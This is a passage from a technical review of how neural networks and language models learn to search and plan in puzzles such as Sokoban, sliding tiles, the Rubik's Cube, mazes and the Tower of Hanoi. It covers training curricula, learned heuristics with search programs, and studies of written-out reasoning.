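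So far the goal has been equally likely to be on any branch, so the order in which the agent tries them makes no difference on average. Yang and colleagues also consider goals that are more likely to be on some branches than others. Suppose a one-level tree has two branches and the goal is on the left one 80% of the time. An agent that tries the left branch first needs 1.4 moves on average, and one that starts with the right needs 2.6. Both always find the goal, so without discounting they earn the same. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first earns 0.96 and the second 0.85. Yang and colleagues prove that, for any discount factor close enough to 1 but below it, the best policy is a depth-first search that tries the likeliest branches first. Their simulated agents learned this order. Discounting delayed rewards therefore gives the agent a reason to add a sound heuristic to its search, which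 a reward for success alone does not.

### Mixing or ordering

Yang and colleagues trained on easy trees before harder ones, while Ran-Milo and colleagues shuffled easy and hard instances together. Both approaches worked, so a fixed order can't be essential in general, and it may not be essential for the tree task either. An untrained agent that chooses at random among three branches and going back up goes straight to the goal one time in 16 on a two-level tree, which is often enough to learn from, but only about once in a million attempts on a ten-level tree.

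A network trained on a shuffled set may also learn the easier instances first. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, analyse a network that must apply L operations in sequence and earns a reward only if the final result is right. The network can already carry out each operation but has to learn which one comes next. They prove that training only on long sequences gives it almost nothing to learn from at the start. When lengths are mixed, the network learns the short sequences first, and what it learns from them makes the next length solvable.

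This works smoothly only if the lengths are close enough together. The table shows how often a network would complete a series, given its chance of getting each step right.

| Chance per step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 64 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 49% | 24% | Less than one in a billion |
| 90% | 81% | 66% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 98% | 96% | 53% |

If the training set contains only 2-step and 64-step series, the network has to get from 90% to 99% accuracy per step almost entirely by practising on 2-step series. It already solves most of these, so it learns less and less from them. Its accuracy on the 64-step series stalls for a long time and then jumps. If the set also includes series of 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps, there is always a length that the network solves only some of the time. When Huang and colleagues trained models to multiply numbers, a mixture with every number of digits led to steady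 progress, while a mixture with wide gaps between digit counts led to long plateaus, some of which never ended.

They also prove that the same network can learn long series directly if it trains on worked solutions, because it then gets feedback on every step. The transformer in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* gets this kind of feedback too, since it trains on complete records of a search. A gradual range of difficulty therefore mainly helps when the reward depends only on the final answer.

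The evidence suggests that easy instances help because they are mixed with hard ones rather than because they come first, as long as the mixture has no wide gaps in difficulty and the easier instances require the same operations as the hard ones. Sorting the instances could still save time, since a network trained on a shuffled set makes many early attempts at problems it can't yet learn from. None of these studies trained the same network on the same instances, once shuffled and once sorted, to measure the time saved.

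Such gaps may explain why Guez and colleagues' networks did worse when trained on 1,000 Sokoban levels than on 900,000, since a small random sample is more likely to have almost no levels in some ranges of difficulty. One could test this by comparing networks trained on 1,000 random levels with networks trained on 1,000 levels spread evenly in difficulty. Difficulty could be measured by how often partly trained networks fail on a level.

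## Sliding tiles and very hard Sokoban levels with a separate search program

A network can help solve hard puzzles without looking ahead itself. In many of the strongest puzzle solvers, the network only estimates how far a position is from the solution or suggests promising moves. A hand-written search program generates future positions, runs the network on them and selects which ones to explore further. Such a solver's success is therefore not evidence that the network itself plans or searches. The DRC, by contrast, plays Sokoban without a separate search program.

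The number of positions these solvers examine shows how much search is still needed after training, and it falls as the network's estimates improve. If harder training lowers this number, the estimates have improved, but the cause could be either a better heuristic or look-ahead inside the network. Hubinger and colleagues expected a hand-written search to make internal search less likely. The experiments below don't test this, because none of them probed the networks for plans.

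### Scrambling backwards from the solution

A Rubik's Cube has 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions and only one of them is solved, so an agent that starts from a scrambled cube and moves at random will practically never earn a reward. In *Solving the Rubik's Cube Without Human Knowledge*, McAleer, Shmakov and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem by starting from the solved cube, making random moves and training on the position after each one. Positions a few moves into a scramble are easy, and later ones are usually harder.

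Agostinelli, McAleer and colleagues (2019), in *Solving the Rubik's cube with deep reinforcement learning and search*, simplified the method and applied it to sliding tiles. Their solver, DeepCubeA, trains a network to estimate the number of moves to the solution. For each training position, they choose a number of scrambling moves at random between 1 and a limit K. They then generate every position one move away and run the network on each. The new target for the original position is

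1 + the lowest of those estimates

and the estimate for the solved position is always 0. If the neighbours of a position have estimates of 2.1, 3.8 and 4.0, its target is 3.1.

At first, only positions next to the solved one get correct targets. Once the network has learned those, positions two moves away get correct targets, and accurate estimates gradually spread to positions further from the solved one. The training set contains easy and hard positions from the beginning, but the network learns the easy ones first. McAleer and colleagues also weighted each position by 1 divided by its number of scrambling moves, because training sometimes failed without this emphasis on easy positions.

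When Agostinelli and colleagues looked further ahead during training, computing the targets from positions two moves away, the network performed no better and training took five times as long. *Beyond Single-Step Updates* (2025) returns to this idea, training heuristics with a limited search on the cube, the 35-puzzle (a 6×6 board) and the light-switching puzzle Lights Out.

### Scramble depth and true distance

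Random moves can undo each other. The solved 15-puzzle has its gap in a corner, so after either first move, three moves are possible and one of them slides the tile back. A third of all two-move scrambles therefore end in the solved position. On the cube, the second quarter turn has a one in twelve chance of undoing the first, and longer scrambles can also return to an earlier position after more moves. *What Matters in Hierarchical Search for Combinatorial Reasoning Problems?* (2024) notes that reversing a random scramble therefore usually gives a longer solution than necessary.

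The gap between the number of scrambling moves and the distance from the solved state widens as scrambles get longer. For cubes that McAleer and colleagues scrambled with 15 moves, the median solution was 13 moves. Even after 1,000 scrambling moves, no cube is more than 26 quarter turns from solved. Doubling the scramble limit therefore doesn't double the solution length, and measuring how hard the training positions are requires measuring their distances separately.

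DeepCubeA's targets come from neighbouring positions, so this inaccuracy doesn't affect them directly, but some methods do train on the number of scrambling moves. *Learning Search-Space Specific Heuristics Using Neural Networks* (2023) warns that these numbers can be inaccurate unless the program detects loops, and uses depth-first search to generate training positions instead. *Self-Supervision is All You Need for Solving Rubik's Cube* (Takano, 2021) avoids distances by training a network to predict the last scrambling move, which a solver can then undo. This gave a better trade-off between solution length and computation than DeepCubeA on the cube, the 15-puzzle and Lights Out.

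### What DeepCubeA's search contributes

The search program in DeepCubeA is a variant of A*. It ranks each position by

λ × moves made so far + estimated moves remaining

where λ is between 0 and 1. Ordinary A* uses 1, and at 0 the program relies entirely on the network's estimate. It also expands thousands of positions at a time, because the hardware can evaluate them together.

DeepCubeA solved every test puzzle. The table gives its results on puzzles scrambled between 1,000 and 10,000 times.

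| Puzzle | Scramble limit in training | Average solution | Shortest possible | Positions generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubik's Cube | 30 | 21.5 moves | 60.3% of the time | 6.6 million |
| 15-puzzle | 500 | 52.0 moves | 99.4% | 3.9 million |
| 24-puzzle | 500 | 89.5 moves | 97.0% | 6.4 million |
| 35-puzzle | 1,000 | 124.6 moves | Unknown | 9.3 million |
| 48-puzzle | 1,000 | 253.4 moves | Unknown | 19.6 million |

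On all four sliding-tile puzzles, DeepCubeA generated between 72,000 and 77,000 positions per move of the solution. It expanded 20,000 positions in each round, and each position has about three possible moves, so a round generated about 60,000 positions and the search needed only slightly more rounds than the solution had moves. Larger puzzles therefore took more search mainly because their solutions were longer. On the 17 hardest 15-puzzles, which need 80 moves, however, DeepCubeA generated 333,000 positions per move and found a shortest solution for only three of them.

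A good hand-made heuristic can be more efficient than a learned one on a small puzzle. A program that looked up distances in precomputed tables generated only about 32,000 positions per 15-puzzle and always found a shortest solution. But on the 24-puzzle it generated 82 billion positions and took over an hour on average, compared with 19 seconds for DeepCubeA.

The number of positions a program generates depends on how many the experimenter chooses to expand at a time, so it isn't the minimum the program needs. Agostinelli and colleagues varied how many were expanded at a time on 100 cubes. With λ at 0, the results were as follows.

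| Positions expanded at a time | Average solution | Positions generated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.3 moves | 7,012 |
| 100 | 28.0 moves | 27,532 |
| 1,000 | 23.5 moves | 217,682 |
| 10,000 | 22.2 moves | 1,947,949 |

Most of the search therefore goes into shortening the solution. Even the smallest search expanded about 580 cube positions, each generating 12 others, to find a 59-move solution. It must often have abandoned one line of moves for another instead of just following the network's best estimate from one position to the next.

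DeepCubeA also can't guarantee a shortest solution, because its network sometimes overestimates the distance. It did so on about a third of 100,000 cubes, though by more than one move on only 2.6% of them. *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train networks that avoid overestimates, without needing known shortest solutions.

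### More training or more search

Chervov, Khoruzhii and colleagues (2025) compare the benefits of training and search more directly in *A Machine Learning Approach That Beats Large Rubik's Cubes*. They trained networks to predict the number of scrambling moves and used them in a beam search. At each step, this search generates all the neighbours of the W positions it has kept, then keeps the W neighbours with the lowest estimates, until it reaches the solved cube.

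Adding training data soon stopped making solutions much shorter, but widening the search kept helping. The gains from data leveled off at about the same point for networks of different sizes and for both 3×3×3 and 4×4×4 cubes. On the cubes used to test DeepCubeA, a ten-layer network found a shortest solution 75.4% of the time with a search width W of about 262,000, and 97.3% of the time with W 64 times as large, at about 16.8 million. With the wider search, a one-layer network with less than a tenth as many weights reached 90.4%, more than the ten-layer network reached with the narrower search.

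Running 26 separately trained networks and keeping the shortest solution for each cube gave the best result, 98.4%. Networks trained on different random scrambles make different mistakes, so adding another network can help even if it is worse on average.

Ziarko, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning*, tried to remove the outside search instead. Their network turns each position into a row of numbers, and training gives similar rows to positions that occur close together in a solution. They use the distance between the current position's row and the goal's row as a heuristic. The network could solve a cube from any starting position without outside search, though its solutions were longer than those found with search.

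This doesn't show that the network does the search itself. The cube's goal and moves never change, so it resembles the single large star on which Noroozizadeh and colleagues' networks learned distances that made look-ahead unnecessary. Sokoban's walls change from level to level. With the usual version of this training, the network learned to tell whether two Sokoban positions came from the same solution by comparing their walls, which doesn't indicate how many moves separate them. Ziarko and colleagues corrected this by also training the network to distinguish nearby positions from distant ones within the same solution.

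Researchers still combine learned heuristics with separate search programs, and *The DeepXube Software Package for Solving Pathfinding Problems with Learned Heuristic Functions* (2026) provides software for doing so.

### One Sokoban level with fewer boxes

In Sokoban, scrambling backwards means pulling boxes away from their targets. DeepCubeA trained on positions made this way and solved all 1,000 of its Boxoban test levels, expanding about 1,050 positions for a solution of 33 moves. The DRC solves about 99% of such levels without outside search, so a search program can improve little on these levels.

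In *Solving Hard AI Planning Instances Using Curriculum-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Feng, Gomes and Selman (2020) chose much harder levels that existing programs had failed to solve. They trained a new network for each level, using easier versions of the same level as a curriculum. To make an easier version, they kept the walls and randomly selected some of the boxes and an equal number of targets. They started with two boxes and added more until the network faced the original level.

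A Monte Carlo tree search looked for solutions by growing a tree of possible continuations. It used the network's suggested pushes and its estimates of the remaining distance to the solution to decide which to explore next. Each new estimate updated the scores of the moves that led to it. After 1,600 rounds, the program made a push and started again from the new position. The network then learned to predict which pushes the search had explored most and how far each position was from the solution.

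Placing individual boxes on targets earned no points. The network could learn from success only when the search placed every selected box on a target, and loops and dead ends got the worst possible score. With an untrained network, the search would never have solved the full level, but it could solve versions with two boxes.

Some of the easier versions have no solution. For example, if a level has two closed rooms with one box and one target in each, a randomly chosen box and target will be in different rooms half the time. Reaching a fixed success rate would therefore be a poor criterion for adding another box. Feng and colleagues instead added one when the success rate had stopped improving for five rounds of training.

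They tested six levels with a limit of 24 hours each. Their method solved four, taking between 9 and 23 hours on a computer with five graphics processors. Sokolution, a specialised Sokoban program, solved one level in an hour, and a general planning program solved none.

On a level with 16 boxes, the network had to train on almost every starting arrangement of two or three boxes before it could move on to versions with more. The number of possible arrangements rose from 14,400 with two boxes to about 166 million with eight, but the number it had to train on hardly changed. By the time it had learned to solve versions with 13 boxes, it could solve the original level.

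Training on versions with more boxes improved the network's suggestions for the full level but made it worse at some versions with fewer boxes. Positions from those versions no longer appeared in training, and its suggestions for them became too poor to guide the search.

### A bandit that chooses the training levels

Feng, Gomes and Selman (2021), in *A Novel Automated Curriculum Strategy to Solve Hard Sokoban Planning Instances*, replaced the fixed order with a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses among options whose rewards are unknown. It favours options that have given high rewards but keeps trying the others. The options were 10,000 versions of a level with different selections of boxes, and the reward measured how much the latest result differed from earlier ones.

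For each version i, the algorithm keeps a running record hᵢ of past results, starting at 0. After an attempt with result x, which is 1 for a solution and 0 for a failure, the payoff and the new record are

payoff = (x − hᵢ)²

new hᵢ = α hᵢ + (1 − α) x

where α determines how slowly the record changes. Say that α is 0.9. The first success on a version that has always failed pays 1 and raises the record to 0.1. Another success pays 0.81. After many successes the record is close to 1 and further successes pay almost nothing, while a version that always fails pays nothing at all.

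If a version is solved with a steady probability p, its average payoff is proportional to p(1 − p). This is highest when p is one half and about a third as high when p is 10% or 90%. The bandit therefore selects versions that the solver can sometimes solve, without using the number of boxes. The payoff only determines which levels to practise on, and the network learns only from complete solutions.

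Feng and colleagues tested the method on 225 levels that four specialised programs had failed to solve, with a limit of 12 hours per level. All the networks in the table also had a curiosity bonus, which steers the search towards unfamiliar positions. The graph network treats squares as linked nodes, which makes it easier to train one network on boards of different shapes.

| Training levels | Solved with a convolutional network | Solved with a graph network |
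|---|---|---|
| Versions of one level, chosen uniformly at random | 52 | 72 |
| Versions of one level, chosen by the bandit | 103 | 115 |
| Versions of all 225 levels together, chosen by the bandit | 105 | 146 |

The comparison between uniform and bandit sampling is unusually well controlled, because both used the same pool of levels, network and time limit. Both methods mix easy and hard levels, so the gain comes from spending more time on levels of suitable difficulty. The bandit first shifted towards versions with few boxes and later towards versions with many, but it kept using the smaller ones throughout. Feng and colleagues think that continuing to mix them is important for fast learning, though they did not test whether it prevents the forgetting they had seen in 2020.

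Adding 3,137 other levels to the training set, each of which at least one existing program could solve, raised the number of levels solved from 146 to 179. The number rose steadily with the number of levels added. Training on easier levels helped with harder ones even when the walls were different, but the added levels also increased variety, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from their lower difficulty.

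The 225 levels were "unsolved" only in the sense that specialised programs had not solved them within the usual limit of ten minutes. To estimate how long Sokolution would need, Feng and colleagues took a 210-step solution found by their own method and started Sokolution from various points along it. Sokolution took 52 seconds from 120 steps before the end, 4 hours from 150 steps and more than 12 hours from 160. They estimate that the whole level would take 682 days, which corresponds to the time growing fourfold with every ten steps. The time grew elevenfold between 140 and 150 steps, however, so the estimate may be too low.

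The tree search used 1,600 rounds per move throughout, so these experiments don't show whether harder training reduced the amount of search needed. Feng and colleagues studied a different search program in 2022 and found that the suggested moves were critical for guiding the search, and that the distance estimates helped further.

### How deep a search MuZero needs

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) varied the amount of search directly in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used DeepMind's MuZero, which learns to predict the consequences of moves, but the tree search that uses these predictions to look ahead is hand-written.

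MuZero uses search to choose moves during training, to produce the targets that the network learns to imitate, and to choose moves in the final test. In Sokoban, with 25 simulations per move, removing some of these uses had large effects.

| Where MuZero used the full search | Sokoban levels solved |
|---|---|
| Targets, training moves and test moves | 97% |
| Targets and training moves | 85% |
| Targets only | About 67% |
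| Training moves only | 0% |

When the full search only chose the training moves and the targets came from looking just one move ahead, the network learned nothing useful in Sokoban. This version matched or beat full MuZero in some other games, including a simplified Pac-Man, so Sokoban evidently depends more on the quality of the targets.

After training with search, MuZero's network could solve 85% of Sokoban levels without it. Hamrick and colleagues don't count Sokoban among the tasks that benefited strongly from search at test time, but search cut the failure rate from 15% to 3%. The 85% isn't evidence of internal look-ahead. MuZero's simulator for Sokoban was a DRC(3,1), but it runs only during search, so the network solved those levels without it.

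Hamrick and colleagues then limited how many moves ahead the search could look during training, keeping the number of simulations the same, and tested the resulting networks without search. Deeper search produced better networks in Sokoban, 9×9 Go, Ms. Pac-Man and a task of swinging a double pendulum upright, but worse ones in the simplified Pac-Man. A limit of two moves was still enough for reasonable results in Sokoban and Go. However, the search judged the positions it reached by the network's value estimate, so this result doesn't mean that Sokoban needs only two moves of look-ahead in general.

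The number of simulations during training mattered more consistently, and larger numbers generally helped in every task up to a point. In Sokoban, extra simulations at test time also helped slightly, up to the maximum of 625. The benefit was more consistent when the search used the real rules of the game instead of MuZero's predictions.

More search did not always help. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's tree search with a breadth-first search, which tries all moves equally and ignores the network's suggestions. With five simulations in Sokoban, it tried each of the five available actions once and chose the one with the highest value estimate. This performed much worse than following the network's suggestions without search. Hamrick and colleagues attribute this to poor value estimates for positions reached by moves the network rarely makes. DeepCubeA's search works without suggested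 moves, perhaps because its network trains on random scrambles and so learns to estimate values after bad moves as well as good ones.

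## Whether written-out search grows with puzzle difficulty

A language model can search without a separate program by writing out its search before it answers. Researchers can count the moves it considers and compare the count with the puzzle's difficulty. However, a longer text isn't necessarily a deeper search, and the model may not use what it has written. Most studies of written search changed only the test puzzles or compared models that had already finished training, so they show how written search changes with puzzle difficulty but not how harder training would affect it.

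### Turning A* into text

A program turns a run of A* into text by printing a line whenever A* adds a square to its list ("create") or expands one ("close"). Each line gives the square's coordinates, the number of moves taken to reach it and the estimated number remaining. In the small maze below, the start is in column 1, row 1, and the exit is two squares to its right.

```
#####        close  1 1  c0 c2
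#@ E#        create 2 1  c1 c1
# ###        create 1 2  c1 c3
#####        close  2 1  c1 c1
             create 3 1  c2 c0
             close  3 1  c2 c0
```

A* never closes the dead end below the start, because its total is 4, compared with 2 for the squares on the way to the exit. The route comes after the last search entry. A transformer trained on many such examples learns to continue the text one token (a word, number or symbol) at a time. In the test, it receives only the maze and has to write both the search and the route.

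Two projects from 2024 established this approach. Lehnert and colleagues trained a transformer called Searchformer on records of A* searches, and in *Stream of Search*, Gandhi and colleagues trained one on written-out searches. In *Planning with Transformers*, Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026) point out a weakness of Searchformer, which has to process the whole growing record at every step. Searchformer's performance fell as the tasks became more complex.

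### Long traces in empty rooms

The length of an A* trace is proportional to the number of operations A* performs, so it directly measures how hard a puzzle is for A*. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) used this to test whether a model writes more when a puzzle needs more search. They trained a transformer with 380 million weights from scratch on 500,000 mazes of 30×30 squares, each paired with its A* trace and a shortest route. All the training mazes came from Wilson's algorithm, which produces random mazes without loops.

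The model found a correct route in 80% of 1,000 new Wilson mazes, and its traces tended to be longer where A*'s were longer. It solved five of 100 empty rooms, which had no walls between the start and the goal. Its trace lengths there had almost no relation to A*'s, and some traces reached the 32,000-token limit without a solution.

Empty rooms are easier for a person than for A*. In Palod and colleagues' printed example, a four-move route takes eight expansions because several routes are equally short and A* explores them all. But these extra expansions don't explain the longest traces. The rooms have 22×22 open squares, and A* creates and closes each square at most once, so at five tokens per entry, a correct trace can't exceed about 4,800 tokens.

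Palod and colleagues also tested 1,000 mazes from each of four other generators. Across all the mazes, the model's trace lengths were only loosely related to A*'s, and for mazes with randomly scattered walls and loops there was no relation. They conclude that trace length depends on how far a puzzle is from the training data rather than on how much computation it needs. They attribute the agreement on Wilson mazes to "approximate recall".

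The test mazes were new, so the model can't have recalled them. It may have learned a version of A* that works only in mazes without loops. In such a maze, the only neighbouring square that A* has already created is the one it came from. In an open room, A* reaches the same square from several sides, so the model has to check its whole record to avoid listing squares again. Wilson mazes have no loops, so training on them never required that check. This would resemble the dead-end filling that Knutson and colleagues found, which also failed once mazes had loops.

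Either way, a long trace can indicate confusion as well as a hard puzzle. The evidence comes from one small model trained by imitation, and Palod and colleagues show the relation in scatter plots without reporting correlations. The evidence is still enough to rule out using trace length alone as a measure of look-ahead.

Search training can carry over better when the model has less to keep track of. In *Transformers in the Dark* (Kim, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a program lists the branches at each point of a hidden tree and roughly estimates their worth, and the model only chooses where to go next. Small transformers trained on records of several search methods learned to imitate those methods, with some success on deeper trees and longer searches than in training. Without such training, Qwen3-8B, a general language model, did no better than a program that picks unexplored points at random,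 and it did worse when it wrote out its reasoning first.

### Search trees from a board game

General language models don't write in a fixed notation, so researchers have to reconstruct their search from ordinary sentences to measure it. Chen, Li and colleagues did this for four-in-a-row in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026). Two players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a 4×9 board, and the first to get four in a line wins. The researchers ran a tournament among 27 models and analysed 9,696 reasoning traces from the 14 whose full reasoning they could read.

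Another language model, GPT-5, converted each piece of reasoning into a tree. The first level contains the moves the player considered making, the second the opponent's replies, and so on. The tree leaves out descriptions of pieces already on the board. To check GPT-5's work, a person built trees for 140 pieces of reasoning. GPT-5's trees had the same maximum depth in 98.6% of cases and were identical in 75%. Most of the others differed only slightly.

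Models with larger trees won more often. GPT-OSS-120B played at two reasoning-effort settings, and at the higher setting it built larger trees and won more. Because the weights were the same at both settings, this is better evidence that extra written search improves play than a comparison between different models.

The trees were shallow, with the deepest line averaging 1.8 plies (a ply is one move by one player) and individual models' averages ranging from 1.0 to 3.5. In 2023, van Opheusden and colleagues estimated that human players of the same game look 4 to 6 plies ahead, and that experts look further. They inferred these depths by fitting a model to people's moves, so the two measurements aren't equivalent.

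Breadth, the number of first moves a model considered, predicted its win rate. After Chen and colleagues accounted for breadth, depth did not improve the prediction. But the analysis covered only 14 models, and depth and breadth tended to rise together, so it could have missed a modest benefit from depth.

They also tested whether the models used the deeper parts of their trees. Suppose a player considers two moves. The first leads to a position worth 5 points by a simple heuristic, but the opponent's best reply reduces it to −2. The second leads to a position worth 3, which falls to 1 after the best reply. A rule that uses the whole tree picks the second move, and a rule that stops after one move picks the first. The one-move rule predicted every language model's choices better than the whole-tree rule. When the two rules disagreed and one of them predicted the model's choice correctly,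 it was the one-move rule 1,236 times and the whole-tree rule 512 times.

In the last test, Chen and colleagues removed paragraphs from the reasoning of three models and had the models choose again. Without the paragraphs about the move they had originally chosen, the models chose a different move in 32%, 39% and 60% of cases. When the researchers put back only the paragraphs that named the original move but no later moves, the rates fell to between 2.5% and 4.5%. Putting back paragraphs about the opponent's replies made almost no further difference.

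The written reasoning therefore affected the choice, but the model hardly needed the details of the deeper lines. This doesn't quite prove that looking deeper had no influence, because a paragraph that names only the first move may contain a verdict that the model reached by examining later moves. The better fit of the one-move rule is separate evidence against such an influence, though it depends on how well the heuristic values positions.

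### Puzzles of adjustable size

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of difficulty and written reasoning. It tested reasoning models, which are language models trained with reinforcement learning to write at length before answering, on four puzzles that could be enlarged without changing the rules.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In Checker Jumping, two rows of n checkers change places, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, the player ferries pairs of people across a river in a small boat without leaving anyone with people they are not allowed to be with. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

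On the smallest puzzles, ordinary versions of the same models did as well as the reasoning versions or better, and used less text. The reasoning versions did better on medium-sized puzzles. On large ones, both failed completely. The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but began to write less near the size at which they failed completely, although they were well below their output limits. The decline was clearest in OpenAI's o3-mini and weaker in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

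Models given a correct algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping still failed at about the same puzzle sizes, even though they only had to carry out the steps. This suggests that the failures came largely from errors in execution. A player who knows the standard procedure for the Tower of Hanoi doesn't have to look ahead, because the procedure determines every move. In that respect, the puzzle resembles the long Sokoban corridors of Monti and colleagues more than a maze with forks.

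Solution length also does not explain the differences between puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare in the training data.

### Output limits, impossible puzzles and accumulating errors

The quickest reply, Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), objected that some of the tests were impossible. At about ten tokens per move, listing the Tower of Hanoi solution takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, so the 13-disk solution exceeded the 64,000-token limit. River Crossing had a worse problem, because some tests with six or more pairs had no solution with the three-person boat. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the general condition for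 solvability, under which a three-person boat can take at most five pairs across.

Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. Their main result still holds, because the models' accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs and at around eight disks. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes well before the output limit, and suggests that models choose to stop early, since some wrote that they were cutting the list of moves short. That could explain why the reasoning got shorter, but not the wrong moves, which typically appeared around move 40 of 255 with eight disks.

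Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Nearly all the answers were correct, in a small number of trials. The models evidently knew the procedure, but the program is a standard textbook example, so writing it doesn't require look-ahead either.

A sharp collapse doesn't need a change in how the model reasons. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that small inaccuracies in attention build up over a long task until one of them pushes the output over to a wrong token. In their formula, accuracy depends on the length of the task, c, a noise rate, r, and the number of directions in which errors can plausibly go, q. When q is 2, it simplifies to

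accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r c²))

The table applies this to the Tower of Hanoi, with c as the number of moves and an illustrative noise rate of 0.0001. For comparison, it also shows a model that makes independent slips at a rate chosen to match the accuracy with seven disks.

| Disks | Moves | Independent slips | Accumulating errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 83% | Over 99% |
| 6 | 63 | 68% | 92% |
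| 7 | 127 | 46% | 46% |
| 8 | 255 | 21% | 14% |
| 9 | 511 | 4% | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.2% | 1% |

As errors accumulate, the model goes from near-perfect to nearly always wrong within a range of four disks, although it follows the same procedure throughout. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with three language models and about 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of the results well but failed completely on one task. It predicts only accuracy, so it doesn't explain why the reasoning gets shorter.

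If long texts cause the errors, splitting the work into small pieces should help. Futuhi and Sturtevant trained small transformers to carry out one instruction at a time, with an outside memory that supplies only the text needed for that step. The system solved the Tower of Hanoi with up to 20 disks, and the 20-disk puzzle takes more than a million moves. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a run of that length with no errors. Futuhi and Sturtevant's training examples spell out the planning procedure, so their system's success shows that it can follow a procedure reliably, not that it discovered look-ahead.

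### What 2026 models can solve

Newer models can handle much harder problems before they fail. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested language models without outside tools on 45 new problems in each of eight planning domains. The Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks. The study has since been updated with a 2026 model. The table compares two of the models with Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planning program that won a track of the 2023 international planning competition. In the scrambled versions, random strings replace all the meaningful names.

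| Problems solved | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | GPT-5, scrambled | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (45) | 29 | 21 | 12 | 34 | 31 |
| Sokoban (45) | 22 | 15 | 7 | 15 | 14 |
| All eight domains (360) | 234 | 205 | 152 | 245 | 231 |

GPT-3.5, an older model, solved none of the 360. In *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved all 48 problems in a Blocksworld set chosen to be hard for conventional planners. Two such planners solved 22 and 13 of them within five minutes each.

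These results overturn the claim that language models can't produce long, valid plans, but they are weaker evidence of deep look-ahead. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from the bottom up. This method needs no search and always works when any valid plan counts. In Sokoban, where a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, the language models still solved fewer problems than the planner.

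Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote much more reasoning on the scrambled problems, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. Scrambling the names doesn't change the moves or solutions, so the puzzles required no more look-ahead. The extra text must come from the unfamiliar wording, much as unfamiliar mazes led to longer traces in the model of Palod and colleagues.

Models still fail on puzzles beyond a certain size. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles and found that accuracy dropped sharply at sizes that depended on the puzzle. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help. They interpret an abrupt drop as a sign of brittle heuristics because they assume a real algorithm would fail gradually. Raju and Netrapalli's formula undermines that assumption, since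 a model can follow a correct algorithm and still fail abruptly.

Even simple puzzles can still be hard if they are long. GPT-5 solved only 34% of a set of Sokoban corridors in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025). Stronger models have come out since all of these tests, so the scores probably understate what the best models can do now.

### Changing the training puzzles

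The closest evidence on harder training comes from Prakash and Buvanesh's experiments with star graphs. The number of branches the model explored in writing depended on the easier graphs in its training set. Ran-Milo and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the training problems, but didn't compare the depth of the written reasoning after easy and hard training.

The two matched mazes described earlier would allow that comparison, because they differ in required look-ahead but not in solution length. If a model trained on mazes with the longer false branch writes out that branch to its end before choosing, its written search has become deeper. A model that uses this search should change its choice when the text is edited to say that the false branch reaches the exit. If its choice stays the same, it has learned to write a longer search without using it.
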